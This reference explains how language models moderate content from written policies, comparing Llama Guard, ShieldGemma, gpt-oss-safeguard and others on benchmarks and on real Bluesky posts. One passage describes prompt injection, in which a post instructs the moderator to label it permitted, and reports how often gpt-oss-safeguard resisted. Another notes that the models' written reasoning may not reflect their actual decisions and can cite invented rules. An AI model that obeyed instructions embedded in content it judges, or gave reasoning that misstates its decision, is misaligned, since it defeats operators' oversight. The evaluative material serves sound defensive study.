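# Language models that moderate from written policies, and whether they fix context failures

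## Why moderation systems get context wrong

Content moderation means deciding what may appear on an online service and what happens to posts that break its rules. Services have used volunteers, paid reviewers, lists of banned words and software trained on examples. Since 2023, when OpenAI proposed using its model GPT-4 for the job, developers have also tried LLM moderators, which are large language models that are given the written rules (the moderation policy) and judge each post against them. Developers hope that a model that handles ordinary language will cope better with dialect, satire, quotation and local meaning, where the older methods have done worst. Whether it does depends a good deal on why the older methods did badly.

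### From broad aims to a rulebook

Large services start from aims that few people dispute, such as protecting users from threats or unwanted nudity, but these aims don't settle individual cases. In its early years, Facebook gave its reviewers about a page of guidance, mostly a list of things to delete, and advised them to take down anything that made them feel bad. This worked while most reviewers were in Palo Alto and resembled the site's main users, American college students, but stopped working once people all over the world were posting and the company had reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad.

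Dave Willner, who drafted most of Facebook's first full rulebook in 2009, wanted a post to get the same answer whoever reviewed it. He compared the job to technical writing, since a company can tell reviewers to delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes. His colleagues took the same approach to threats. They told reviewers to remove any post that specified at least three of four details (a time, a place, a method and a target), rather than judge whether the threat seemed credible.

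When Facebook trained reviewers in India around 2010, it gave them a list of observable features for identifying sexual pictures, but also told them to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, the team was removing pictures of open-mouth kissing.

Legal scholars call this a move from standards to rules, and it has much to do with company size. Robyn Caplan's *Content or Context Moderation?*, which draws on interviews with ten major platforms, found that each way of organising the work involves a different trade-off between context and consistency. Small in-house teams often write and enforce policy in the same room, while companies like Facebook and Google separate the two jobs and automate what they can. Facebook had about 15,000 human moderators in 2020, according to Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques*, and rules that different people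 will apply the same way are appealing at that size.

For example, Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it restricts nudity because some users are sensitive to it and because some images show people who are underage or did not consent. Under its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy, reviewers apply a list of visible body parts, with exceptions for breastfeeding, protest and a few other settings. A reviewer can check a photo for a nipple in a second or two, but consent is much harder to see.

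### Keyword filters and trained classifiers

The simplest automated tool is a keyword filter, which compares each post with a list of words and blocks the matches or queues them for review. It is cheap to run, and anyone can see why a post matched. But a slur on the list triggers the filter whether the writer is using it, quoting it or complaining about it, and a small change in spelling evades it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gives examples of evasion in its 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, including "unalive" for death, "c0vid" for the disease, and "dinner parties" as a name for anti-vaccine groups.

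A trained classifier learns from examples instead of a word list. People first label a large number of posts, for example as toxic or not toxic. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The model then scores each new post, and the service removes posts that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a person for review. The model learns the policy only through the labels and never receives its text as input, so a policy change generally requires new labels and retraining.

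The best-known classifier for text is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment section of the *New York Times*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and where it falls short. Perspective takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The number doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it, and users have had to choose their own cut-off. The score also doesn't depend on the sender, the target or the preceding conversation, so a joke between friends gets the same score as an insult to a stranger if the words are the same.

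Classifiers can also learn accidental patterns from labelled examples. In Jigsaw's early tests, its classifier rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites studies in which classifiers similarly associated features of African American English with toxicity.

### The breast-cancer case

Classifiers for images have the same basic design. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for "Pink October", a breast-cancer awareness campaign. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A classifier Facebook had trained to find nudity in photos removed the post, even though Facebook's written rules expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast-cancer awareness and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the image.

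The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Board had taken the case and well after the campaign month had ended. In its January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Board found that the automated system had failed to recognise the words on the image. It asked for better detection of text on images, human review on appeal and regular audits of automated removals.

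Meta did the first of these. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, engineers improved the detection of breast-cancer context in July 2021, and over thirty days in early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed automatically. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up. The mistake also recurred. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers fifteen more posts from October and November 2024, including drawings of symptoms and photos of mastectomy scars. Meta had removed all fifteen and restored them only when the Board asked. These appeals show that a clear written exception and an improved classifier had not solved the problem, though they don't give an error rate.

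### Four sources of context failure

A context failure is a moderation decision that is wrong because it was made without considering something the post's meaning depends on. This can happen in four ways, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the error comes from missing information, when the reviewer never receives the fact that would settle the case. For example, someone might report the message "Nice to see you again today" as harassment. The message looks friendly, and only the sender's forty earlier messages, which the reviewer cannot open, show that it is stalking.

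A moderator misreads a post when they have all the relevant facts but fail to understand it. For example, a moderator might remove "Nobody should ever call immigrants vermin" as an attack on immigrants, even though the sentence alone is enough to show that it isn't one.

A defective rule can defeat its own purpose even when it is applied correctly. In July 2024 an Instagram user posted a photo of two bare-chested women of the Himba people of Namibia, for whom such dress is customary. Meta's published nudity rule had no exception for this, so a classifier removed the photo and a human reviewer upheld the removal. Only Meta's policy teams could have made an allowance, and nobody sent them the post. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) and asked Meta to publish an exception. Meta had argued that the women's consent was unclear, but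 the Board saw enough signs of consent in the photo.

The same decision includes a contested case, meaning a post on which competent, informed people disagree. A German newspaper had illustrated an article about a Mayan village with a photo of a bare-chested woman who was apparently Karo, from Ethiopia. The Board members had the same facts and the same policy, but they disagreed about whether to remove the photo. Most wanted it removed because the article had nothing to do with any tradition of nudity. A minority thought the mix-up was a minor mistake and would have left the photo up.

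The error on the Brazilian post falls somewhere between missing information and misreading. The decisive words were in the image file, but a detector built to find nudity had no real way to use them. Meta's fix in effect supplied that information.

Better information does not fix a defective rule, and people will still disagree about contested cases even if the model is more capable. Fixing one failure can also leave another in place. A model that understands sarcasm perfectly well might still remove a sarcastic reply because it never received the post being answered. The rest of this reference therefore uses the four sources to check whether each reported improvement removed a failure or only shifted it elsewhere.

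### How researchers count errors

Most of the evidence on moderation consists of a few standard measures. The table below shows a moderator's invented decisions on 100 posts, 20 of which actually break the policy.

| Invented example | Flagged | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Permitted | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the moderator wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of violating posts that it misses, 4 out of 20, or 20%. Lowering a classifier's threshold usually reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate.

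F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violated the policy (16 of 24, or 67%), and recall is the share of violating posts that the moderator flagged (16 of 20, or 80%). These give an F1 of 0.73. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what would be expected by chance. The moderator's decisions match the correct labels on 88 of the 100 posts. If the moderator had flagged 24 posts at random, about 66 decisions would still have matched, because most posts are permitted and the moderator leaves most posts up. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. A moderator that flagged nothing would be right on 80 of the 100 posts but have a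 kappa of 0.

F1 depends heavily on the share of posts that break the policy. If only 1 post in 100 does and the moderator keeps the same two error rates, then out of 10,000 posts it catches 80 violations and wrongly flags 990 permitted posts, and F1 drops from 0.73 to 0.14. A moderator can therefore score well on a test set that is half hate speech and still wrongly remove many posts on a real service. All of these measures also require labels that are treated as correct, and in contested cases those labels are only somebody's judgment.

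### HateCheck

An overall score doesn't show which posts a system gets wrong. To find out, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 3,728 short English sentences in *HateCheck* and sorted them into 29 tests of one skill each. They chose the skills from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including slurs, threats and disguised spellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that look similar, often with only a few words changed, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants". A system that only reacts to alarming words will do well on the hateful sentences and badly on the harmless ones.

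This happened to Perspective, a tool built for online comments, when the team tested its "identity attack" score in December 2020, using a cut-off of 50%.

| Type of sentence | Correct answer | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | hateful | 100.0% |
| Harmless profanity | not hateful | 98.0% |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slur (used with pride or familiarity) | not hateful | 28.4% |
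| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 15.6% |

Over the whole suite, Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful sentences but wrongly flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones. Two classifiers that the team built by training BERT, an older Google language model, on labelled tweets also failed most of the negation and counter-speech tests. SiftNinja, a commercial tool, caught only 9% of the hateful sentences. It cleared 86.6% of the harmless ones, largely because it flagged so little.

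The profanity rows show that a classifier can learn to separate two uses of the same word. The test cannot show why Perspective had learned this for swearing but not for slurs. Gaps in the training data or a limit in the model itself would explain it.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck has a narrow scope. Failing a test reveals a weakness, but passing shows only that this particular weakness did not appear. Each item is one English text with no thread, picture or author attached. The team left out humour because their interviewees could not agree on when a joke is hateful, and they dropped sentences on which their annotators disagreed. Of the four sources, HateCheck therefore tests almost only misreading. Even its reclaimed slurs are easier to judge than those in real posts, where the answer often depends on who is speaking. The sentences have also been public for years, so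 newer models may have been trained on them.

### The move to language models

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Many studies use Perspective as a baseline to compare newer systems against, but after the closure nobody will be able to run it on new posts. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million existing texts so that some comparison remains possible.

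Chance and Chang treat the closure as part of a wider shift towards LLM moderators, and Meta, the largest social media company, is moving the same way. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report from June, says Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, with language models doing most of it. In October the Oversight Board announced research for *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which is to give companies guidance on using these models without suppressing free expression.

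## From policy text to a decision

Policy-as-prompt means giving a language model the written policy along with the post, so that a moderation team can change decisions by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier. Four designs have shaped this approach. OpenAI intended its 2023 GPT-4 workflow for online platforms. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, meaning models trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe, and both were built to screen conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) takes either platform posts or chatbot conversations.

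To compare them, imagine a neighbourhood forum with a three-line policy:

1. Remove posts that insult people because of their nationality, ethnicity or religion.
2. Allow posts that quote such an insult in order to report or criticise it.
3. Remove posts that threaten someone with violence.

A member writes: "Man on the 14 bus told my mum to 'crawl back to the sewer with the other Romanians'. Nobody said a word." Most people would leave this post up under line 2, although it repeats an insult and the writer never says outright that the insult was wrong. The outputs for this post below are invented to illustrate how each design works.

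### OpenAI's GPT-4 workflow

The earliest of the four designs comes from OpenAI's blog post *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), which acknowledges Dave Willner, who had drafted most of Facebook's first full rulebook. Policy experts write a policy and label a small number of examples to create a "golden set" of correct answers. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing those answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous wording, and clarify the policy. They repeat this process until they are satisfied. For large volumes of posts, OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

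On the forum, the experts might label the bus post as permitted while GPT-4 labels it a violation of line 1. When they ask for a reason, GPT-4's explanation is that the writer repeats the insult without criticising it. The experts notice that line 2 doesn't specify whether a writer has to state disapproval, so they add a sentence that counts an account of an incident as reporting even without comment. When they run the labels again, GPT-4 permits the post. They have to rerun the labels to find out whether the new sentence works, because GPT-4's explanation might not describe what led to the first label.

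OpenAI said the workflow cuts the time needed to develop and customise a policy from months to hours. It gave no timings to support this, did not describe a policy that had gone through the loop, and did not explain what usually takes months. A model can label test posts faster than reviewers who are still learning a new rule. But people still have to decide what the policy should be, which could account for much of the delay at a large company.

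The experts also revise the wording until GPT-4 agrees with them on one small set of posts. That agreement doesn't show how the policy will work on other posts. To find out, they would need to label new examples, which OpenAI's steps don't include.

A smaller model trained only on posts and GPT-4's labels is a classifier of the older kind, like Perspective. It has to be retrained after each policy change, although GPT-4 makes the relabelling much cheaper. It could also learn to treat any post with "sewer" next to a nationality as a violation, and miss the exception for quotation that the experts had just clarified.

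### Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced Meta's model for checking what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. They argued that tools for moderating online comments, including Perspective, are poorly suited to this job, partly because those tools apply a fixed policy and don't distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's reply.

Llama Guard's input has four parts:

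- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's
- a numbered list of forbidden categories, with descriptions of what is and isn't allowed in each
- the conversation
- the required output format

The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the categories the text violates. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability that the first token is "unsafe" therefore also serves as a score, and an operator can set a threshold on it.

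Meta made the model by instruction tuning, or training a language model on instructions paired with correct responses. The team started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and used about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, keeping a quarter for testing. They wanted the model to judge only by the categories in its input, so they altered some of the examples. In some, they deleted categories the text did not violate. In others, they deleted every category the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model trained this way should learn that even a threat is "safe" if the supplied list doesn't forbid threats.

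The forum's operator would combine lines 1 and 2 into one category that forbids insults and allows quotation, and make line 3 a second category. The operator would then submit the bus post as a user's message. Llama Guard might return "safe", or "unsafe" with the code for the first category. It gives no reason in either case, so the operator cannot tell whether the exception for quotation affected the result.

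To test how well the model adapts to a new policy, Inan and colleagues used 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. They scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall without requiring a choice of threshold. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
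| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, briefly described | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, trained for these categories | 0.856 |

Changing the categories raised the score by only 0.010, and adding examples raised it by another 0.025. The two policies may have been too similar to produce a larger gain, or the model may have relied mostly on what it learned in training rather than on the new text. This test cannot separate the two explanations, since that requires a policy that conflicts with what the model learned.

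Later versions kept the output format and changed the categories. Llama Guard 3, as described in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, uses a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. It works in eight languages and also covers chatbots' use of search and code tools. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies text and images together, and Meta optimised it for English.

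Meta designed the later models closely around chatbots, as the 14 default categories in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* show. Most of the descriptions begin with "AI models should not create content that", and one rules out specialised financial, medical or legal advice. On a social network, that rule would cover a nurse explaining a dosage to a friend. Operators can replace the descriptions, but that doesn't undo the training.

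### ShieldGemma

Google released ShieldGemma, also for chatbots, in July 2024. To make it, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on 10,500 mostly synthetic examples, half of them messages a user might send to a chatbot and half a chatbot's answers. One of the requests they generated was for a workplace report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are.

ShieldGemma's prompt contains the text, a guideline such as "No Hate Speech" with its definition, and a question about whether the text violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number for each one, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. ShieldGemma's violation score uses just the logits for "Yes" and "No":

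score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the bus post gets a logit of 2.0 for "Yes" and 2.5 for "No", then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(2.5) is about 12.18. The score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 12.18), or 0.38. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so equal logits always give 0.5, and a "Yes" logit that is 1 higher gives 0.73. The sample code in Google's *ShieldGemma model card* shows a score of 0.73 for the request "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you", checked against the harassment guideline.

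The forum then has to choose a threshold. At 0.5 the bus post stays up, and at 0.3 the forum flags it. Zeng and colleagues warn that their models may be too quick to find violations, and advise operators to adjust the threshold for their own use. Adjusting it only helps if the model ranks posts in roughly the right order. If the model misreads a real insult that another member posts in coded language and scores it 0.35, any threshold that flags the insult will also flag the bus post.

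How the operator divides up the policy also matters. Google trained ShieldGemma with a separate guideline for each type of harm, so the forum would ask about insults and threats separately and use the higher score. Lines 1 and 2 have to go in the same guideline. Otherwise, the question about insults would lack its exception, and the model could correctly answer "Yes" for the bus post. Google's own hate speech guideline includes an exception for positive references to protected groups.

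ShieldGemma's standard prompt also includes an instruction to explain the answer step by step, but only after the "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the first token, so the explanation cannot affect it. Google recommends using the model only for scores. It also warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how the operator words a guideline and may behave unpredictably when a case depends on ambiguity or nuance. Cases involving quotation, satire or dialect often do.

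On the 1,680 OpenAI texts, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for a 2023 version of GPT-4. ShieldGemma's score uses the threshold that worked best on the test, which an operator would not know in advance.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two text-only models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. An operator supplies a policy and some content, and the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before giving a label. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the models to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use them to find fake reviews. The chat platform Discord helped test them. But OpenAI developed the method as an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it uses mainly to check its own AI products.

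OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. The reward depended on the final label, and OpenAI says it did not directly optimize gpt-oss-safeguard's chains of thought.

The forum could supply all three lines together. The model might write that the post contains an insult based on nationality, that the quotation marks and the words "told my mum" attribute it to someone else, and that line 2 therefore applies. It would then label the post as permitted. Because the model writes this reasoning before the label, working through the exception can change the label. The reasoning still might not explain the decision accurately. OpenAI warns that the chains of thought can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the supplied policy.

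OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the main results. In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and labeled every text under all of them. A text counted as correct only if every label matched the experts' answers. The other two tests used the OpenAI texts mentioned above and ToxicChat, a public set of users' messages to a chatbot.

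| Model (2025) | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI texts | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The model could score 46.3% and still get most individual decisions right. If its errors were independent, it could reach that score by being right about 86% of the time on each of five policies, or about 93% of the time on each of ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on each one.

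The extra training in applying policies clearly helped on this test. gpt-oss-120b, the general model that OpenAI started from, scored only 32.5%. The lead over GPT-5 is small, though. OpenAI's own experts also supplied the correct answers, so a model trained to match experts at OpenAI has an advantage that it might not have on another company's policy. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard. On the OpenAI texts, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, barely above the 82.1% of ShieldGemma, a much smaller model from 2024, although the two teams used different policies and prompts.

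OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. A policy prompt is most useful when a rule is new or when nobody has enough examples of violations. OpenAI has kept building dedicated classifiers, and in November 2026 it published a model card for one that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026).

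The other limit is that writing out reasoning for every post takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews only that content. A platform that copies this arrangement keeps some of the old weaknesses, because the reasoning model never reviews a coded insult that the first classifier misses.

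A model that takes instructions in ordinary language can also follow instructions contained in the post it is judging. A member could add a line telling the moderator to label the post as permitted. OpenAI tested a similar attack in a chat setting, using user messages meant to make the model write a phrase that its operator had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the models OpenAI built them from. Keyword filters don't have this weakness because they don't follow instructions.

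### Newer models in 2026

OpenAI has since added policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) offers them as ready-made prompts on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps or overly broad filtering. Facebook's first reviewers had the same problem with a page of general guidance.

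Other developers have tried to make policy-reading models cheaper to run. In August 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the model computes a score from the logits for "yes" and "no", as ShieldGemma does, but Mistral trained it to handle policies that were not in its training data. The team wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated one policy but not a similar one. To classify these texts correctly, a model has to learn how the policies differ, not just whether a text sounds harmful.

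Shieldstral answers one yes/no question per call, and Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* advises operators to send a separate query for each policy. The forum would need one query for insults, which would include the exception for quotation, and another for threats.

Two other systems make reasoning optional. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), the operator can supply a custom policy and switch on a short chain of thought before the verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that receives a list of policies, predicts how hard each one will be to apply to the text, and writes out reasoning only for the hard ones. On the bus post, it could rule out the threat line immediately and reason only about the insult line. This approach depends on the model recognising which cases are hard. If it mistakes the post for an obvious insult, it will skip the reasoning that might have corrected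 the error.

### Guard models on social media posts

Most test results for guard models come from chatbot conversations or the developers' own data. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran two of these models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers drew 1,000 posts at random. Two of them labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 across the whole study. The team also collected 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities, and found no violations.

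The team compared each guard model with the general-purpose model its developer started from. The table also includes Google's Gemini 3.5 and Bluesky's own moderation, which combines automated tools with human reviewers.

| Moderator | Policy supplied | Precision | Recall | F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | its own | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
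| Llama 4 Scout (general) | Bluesky's | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral's general model | Bluesky's | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 (general) | Bluesky's | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0% |

Giving Llama Guard 4 the Bluesky policy helped, but it still did worse than Llama 4 Scout, the general model without the extra guard training. In 2023 the reverse was true at a smaller scale. When Inan and colleagues tried plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat without further training, it produced only malformed answers. General models have since become good enough at following instructions that training on a fixed list of chatbot hazards can make them worse at judging social media posts.

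Shieldstral found nearly all the violations, but it also flagged about a third of the random posts, and only 7 in 100 of its flags were right. A fixed list cannot explain this result, because Mistral trained Shieldstral on many different policies. Bluesky's full policy is about 3,000 words long. If the researchers put all of it into one query, against Mistral's advice, that could explain some of the false positives.

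Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts violated the policy, so changing a few labels would noticeably change these scores. The gap between Llama Guard and its base model is better supported, because it also appeared in two other sets of 1,000 posts with many more violations. Even Gemini 3.5, which had the best result, missed a third of the violations, and nearly half of its flags were wrong.

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the detailed policy with past moderation decisions, much as Inan and colleagues had added examples to Llama Guard's prompt. With ten typical posts for each type of violation, Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the written policy (an F1 of 0.59). Choosing the past decisions most similar to the new post worked worse, because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude. The examples also made Gemma 4, which platforms can run themselves, about 6.5 times slower.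 For a platform that already has a detailed policy, these results favour supplying the written policy.

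## Whether the decision follows the written policy

Policy-as-prompt is based on the assumption that decisions change to match edits to the policy. For example, if Meta had used an LLM moderator and added an exception for traditional dress, the photo of the two Himba women should have stayed up. Llama Guard's good score with OpenAI's categories did not show whether this assumption holds, because the model might have relied mostly on its training.

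To find out how the written policy affects a model's decisions, researchers change one part of the set-up and keep the rest fixed. If they delete a rule, the model should allow the posts that only that rule prohibited. Reordering or rewording the rules should not change any decisions. Switching to another competent model, or changing which protected group a hateful sentence names, should make little difference.

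### Deleting the broken rule

Suppose the neighbourhood forum drops line 1, its ban on insults, but keeps its ban on threats. A member then posts an insult about Romanians that contains no threat. The insult is no less unpleasant, but the forum no longer forbids it, so a moderator that follows the written policy should leave it up.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran this test on two small models. Qwen3-4B is a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, which they tried with and without written reasoning. DynaGuard-8B is a guard model trained to apply whatever rules an operator supplies. The texts were mostly chatbot conversations from the DynaBench benchmark, which pairs each text with about 14 rules on average and up to 91. The team took texts that broke a rule, deleted only the rules each text broke, and ran the models again.

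The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change from "unsafe" to "safe" after the deletion. Only a text that the model flagged in the first place can flip, so the calculation is:

flip rate = flagged texts that become "safe" / violating texts flagged under the full policy

A model that followed the policy perfectly would score 100%. Qwen3-4B scored 64%, and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B scored only 36%, although it was the model trained for this task.

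Suppose DynaGuard-8B has correctly flagged 100 posts under one rule, and the platform then deletes that rule to allow such posts. The 36% figure means that the model would now permit 36 of the posts and keep flagging the other 64, which have become false positives. The platform might not notice if it only checked whether the model still caught violations of the remaining rules.

The policy did have some effect on DynaGuard-8B's verdicts. When Li and colleagues removed the entire list of rules, all the models called nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. Any list of rules may prompt DynaGuard-8B to look for a violation, which it then judges largely by its general sense of what is harmful. Some texts may also have broken one of the remaining rules without being labeled as violations, in which case the model was right to keep flagging them. But Qwen3-4B was scored against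 the same labels and changed its verdict far more often.

The two models' rates are not perfectly comparable. Qwen3-4B flagged few violations (its F1 on a version of this benchmark was 27%), so its 64% must come from a fairly small number of texts. Li and colleagues didn't run the deletion test on any large model, but platforms could run it on their own moderators, since it only requires posts whose violated rule is already known.

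*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for images. The team took about 60 harmful images and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labelled every image under five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and marked all of them as allowed under the most permissive one. Under that policy, QwenGuard-7B, a guard model for images, still flagged 84% of them. The policy did mention limits on incitement and harassment, which might excuse some of these flags, but half of the images were the harmless versions, so the model must have flagged many of those too.

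### Changing the order or the wording

The order of the forum's three lines doesn't set their priority, so reversing it should not change a model's verdict. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 texts from another benchmark, GuardSet-X. The models they tested included GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning. The last column in the table below shows the share of texts on which each model gave the same verdict in every order.

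| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy, which means about seven more wrong verdicts per 100 texts. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points, but that is no more reassuring, because the order shouldn't affect accuracy. The change in accuracy also understates how often the order changes the verdict. Qwen3-4B without reasoning changed its verdict on about 20 texts in 100 but lost less than 3 points, because the errors it corrected largely offset the ones it introduced.

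Rewording the policy has a similar effect. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a team at Spotify tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or as a violation of one category, such as hate or self-harm. The team rewrote the policy in several styles while trying to keep its meaning. The version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and the wordiest version gave the lowest. Accuracy also changed when the team supplied the policy in a structured data format (XML, YAML or JSON) instead of plain text.

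A shortened version of the policy and one with altered punctuation had almost the same accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%, but the model answered some of the same requests differently under each. On 1,000 requests, each version would lead to about 210 mistakes. If those mistakes fell on entirely different requests, the two versions would disagree on about 420 of them. The real number could be much lower, but we can't tell from the accuracy scores alone.

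Palla and colleagues also added facts and examples to the policy in stages, as platforms do over the years. This raised average accuracy, whereas adding words without substance had not helped. The gains were uneven across categories, so a team that improves its policy on hate would still need to check how its decisions on self-harm changed.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which small edits to a policy reversed a verdict. A DeepSeek model judged the record of an AI agent that had retrieved and republished copyrighted public-health material. The model answered "safe" all three times under the original policy, and gave the same answer when the researchers put the policy into the passive voice. When they replaced some words with synonyms, or moved an exception to the front, it answered "unsafe" and treated the material as a copyright problem. The three identical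 answers under the original policy make random variation an unlikely explanation. This is a single case about an agent's actions, so it doesn't show how often rewording changes decisions on posts.

These results complicate the workflow that OpenAI proposed in 2023. When GPT-4 permits the bus post after the experts' edit, the label may have changed because the edit clarified the policy, or only because of how the edit was worded. The experts could check by trying other sentences with the same meaning. Palla and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, along with a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without that log, it is hard to tell later whether a wrong decision came from the policy, its wording or the model.

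### Giving the same text to different models

A platform that replaces its model usually keeps its policy. Models differ widely in what they classify as hateful by default, so the switch could change many decisions unless the policy settles most of them.

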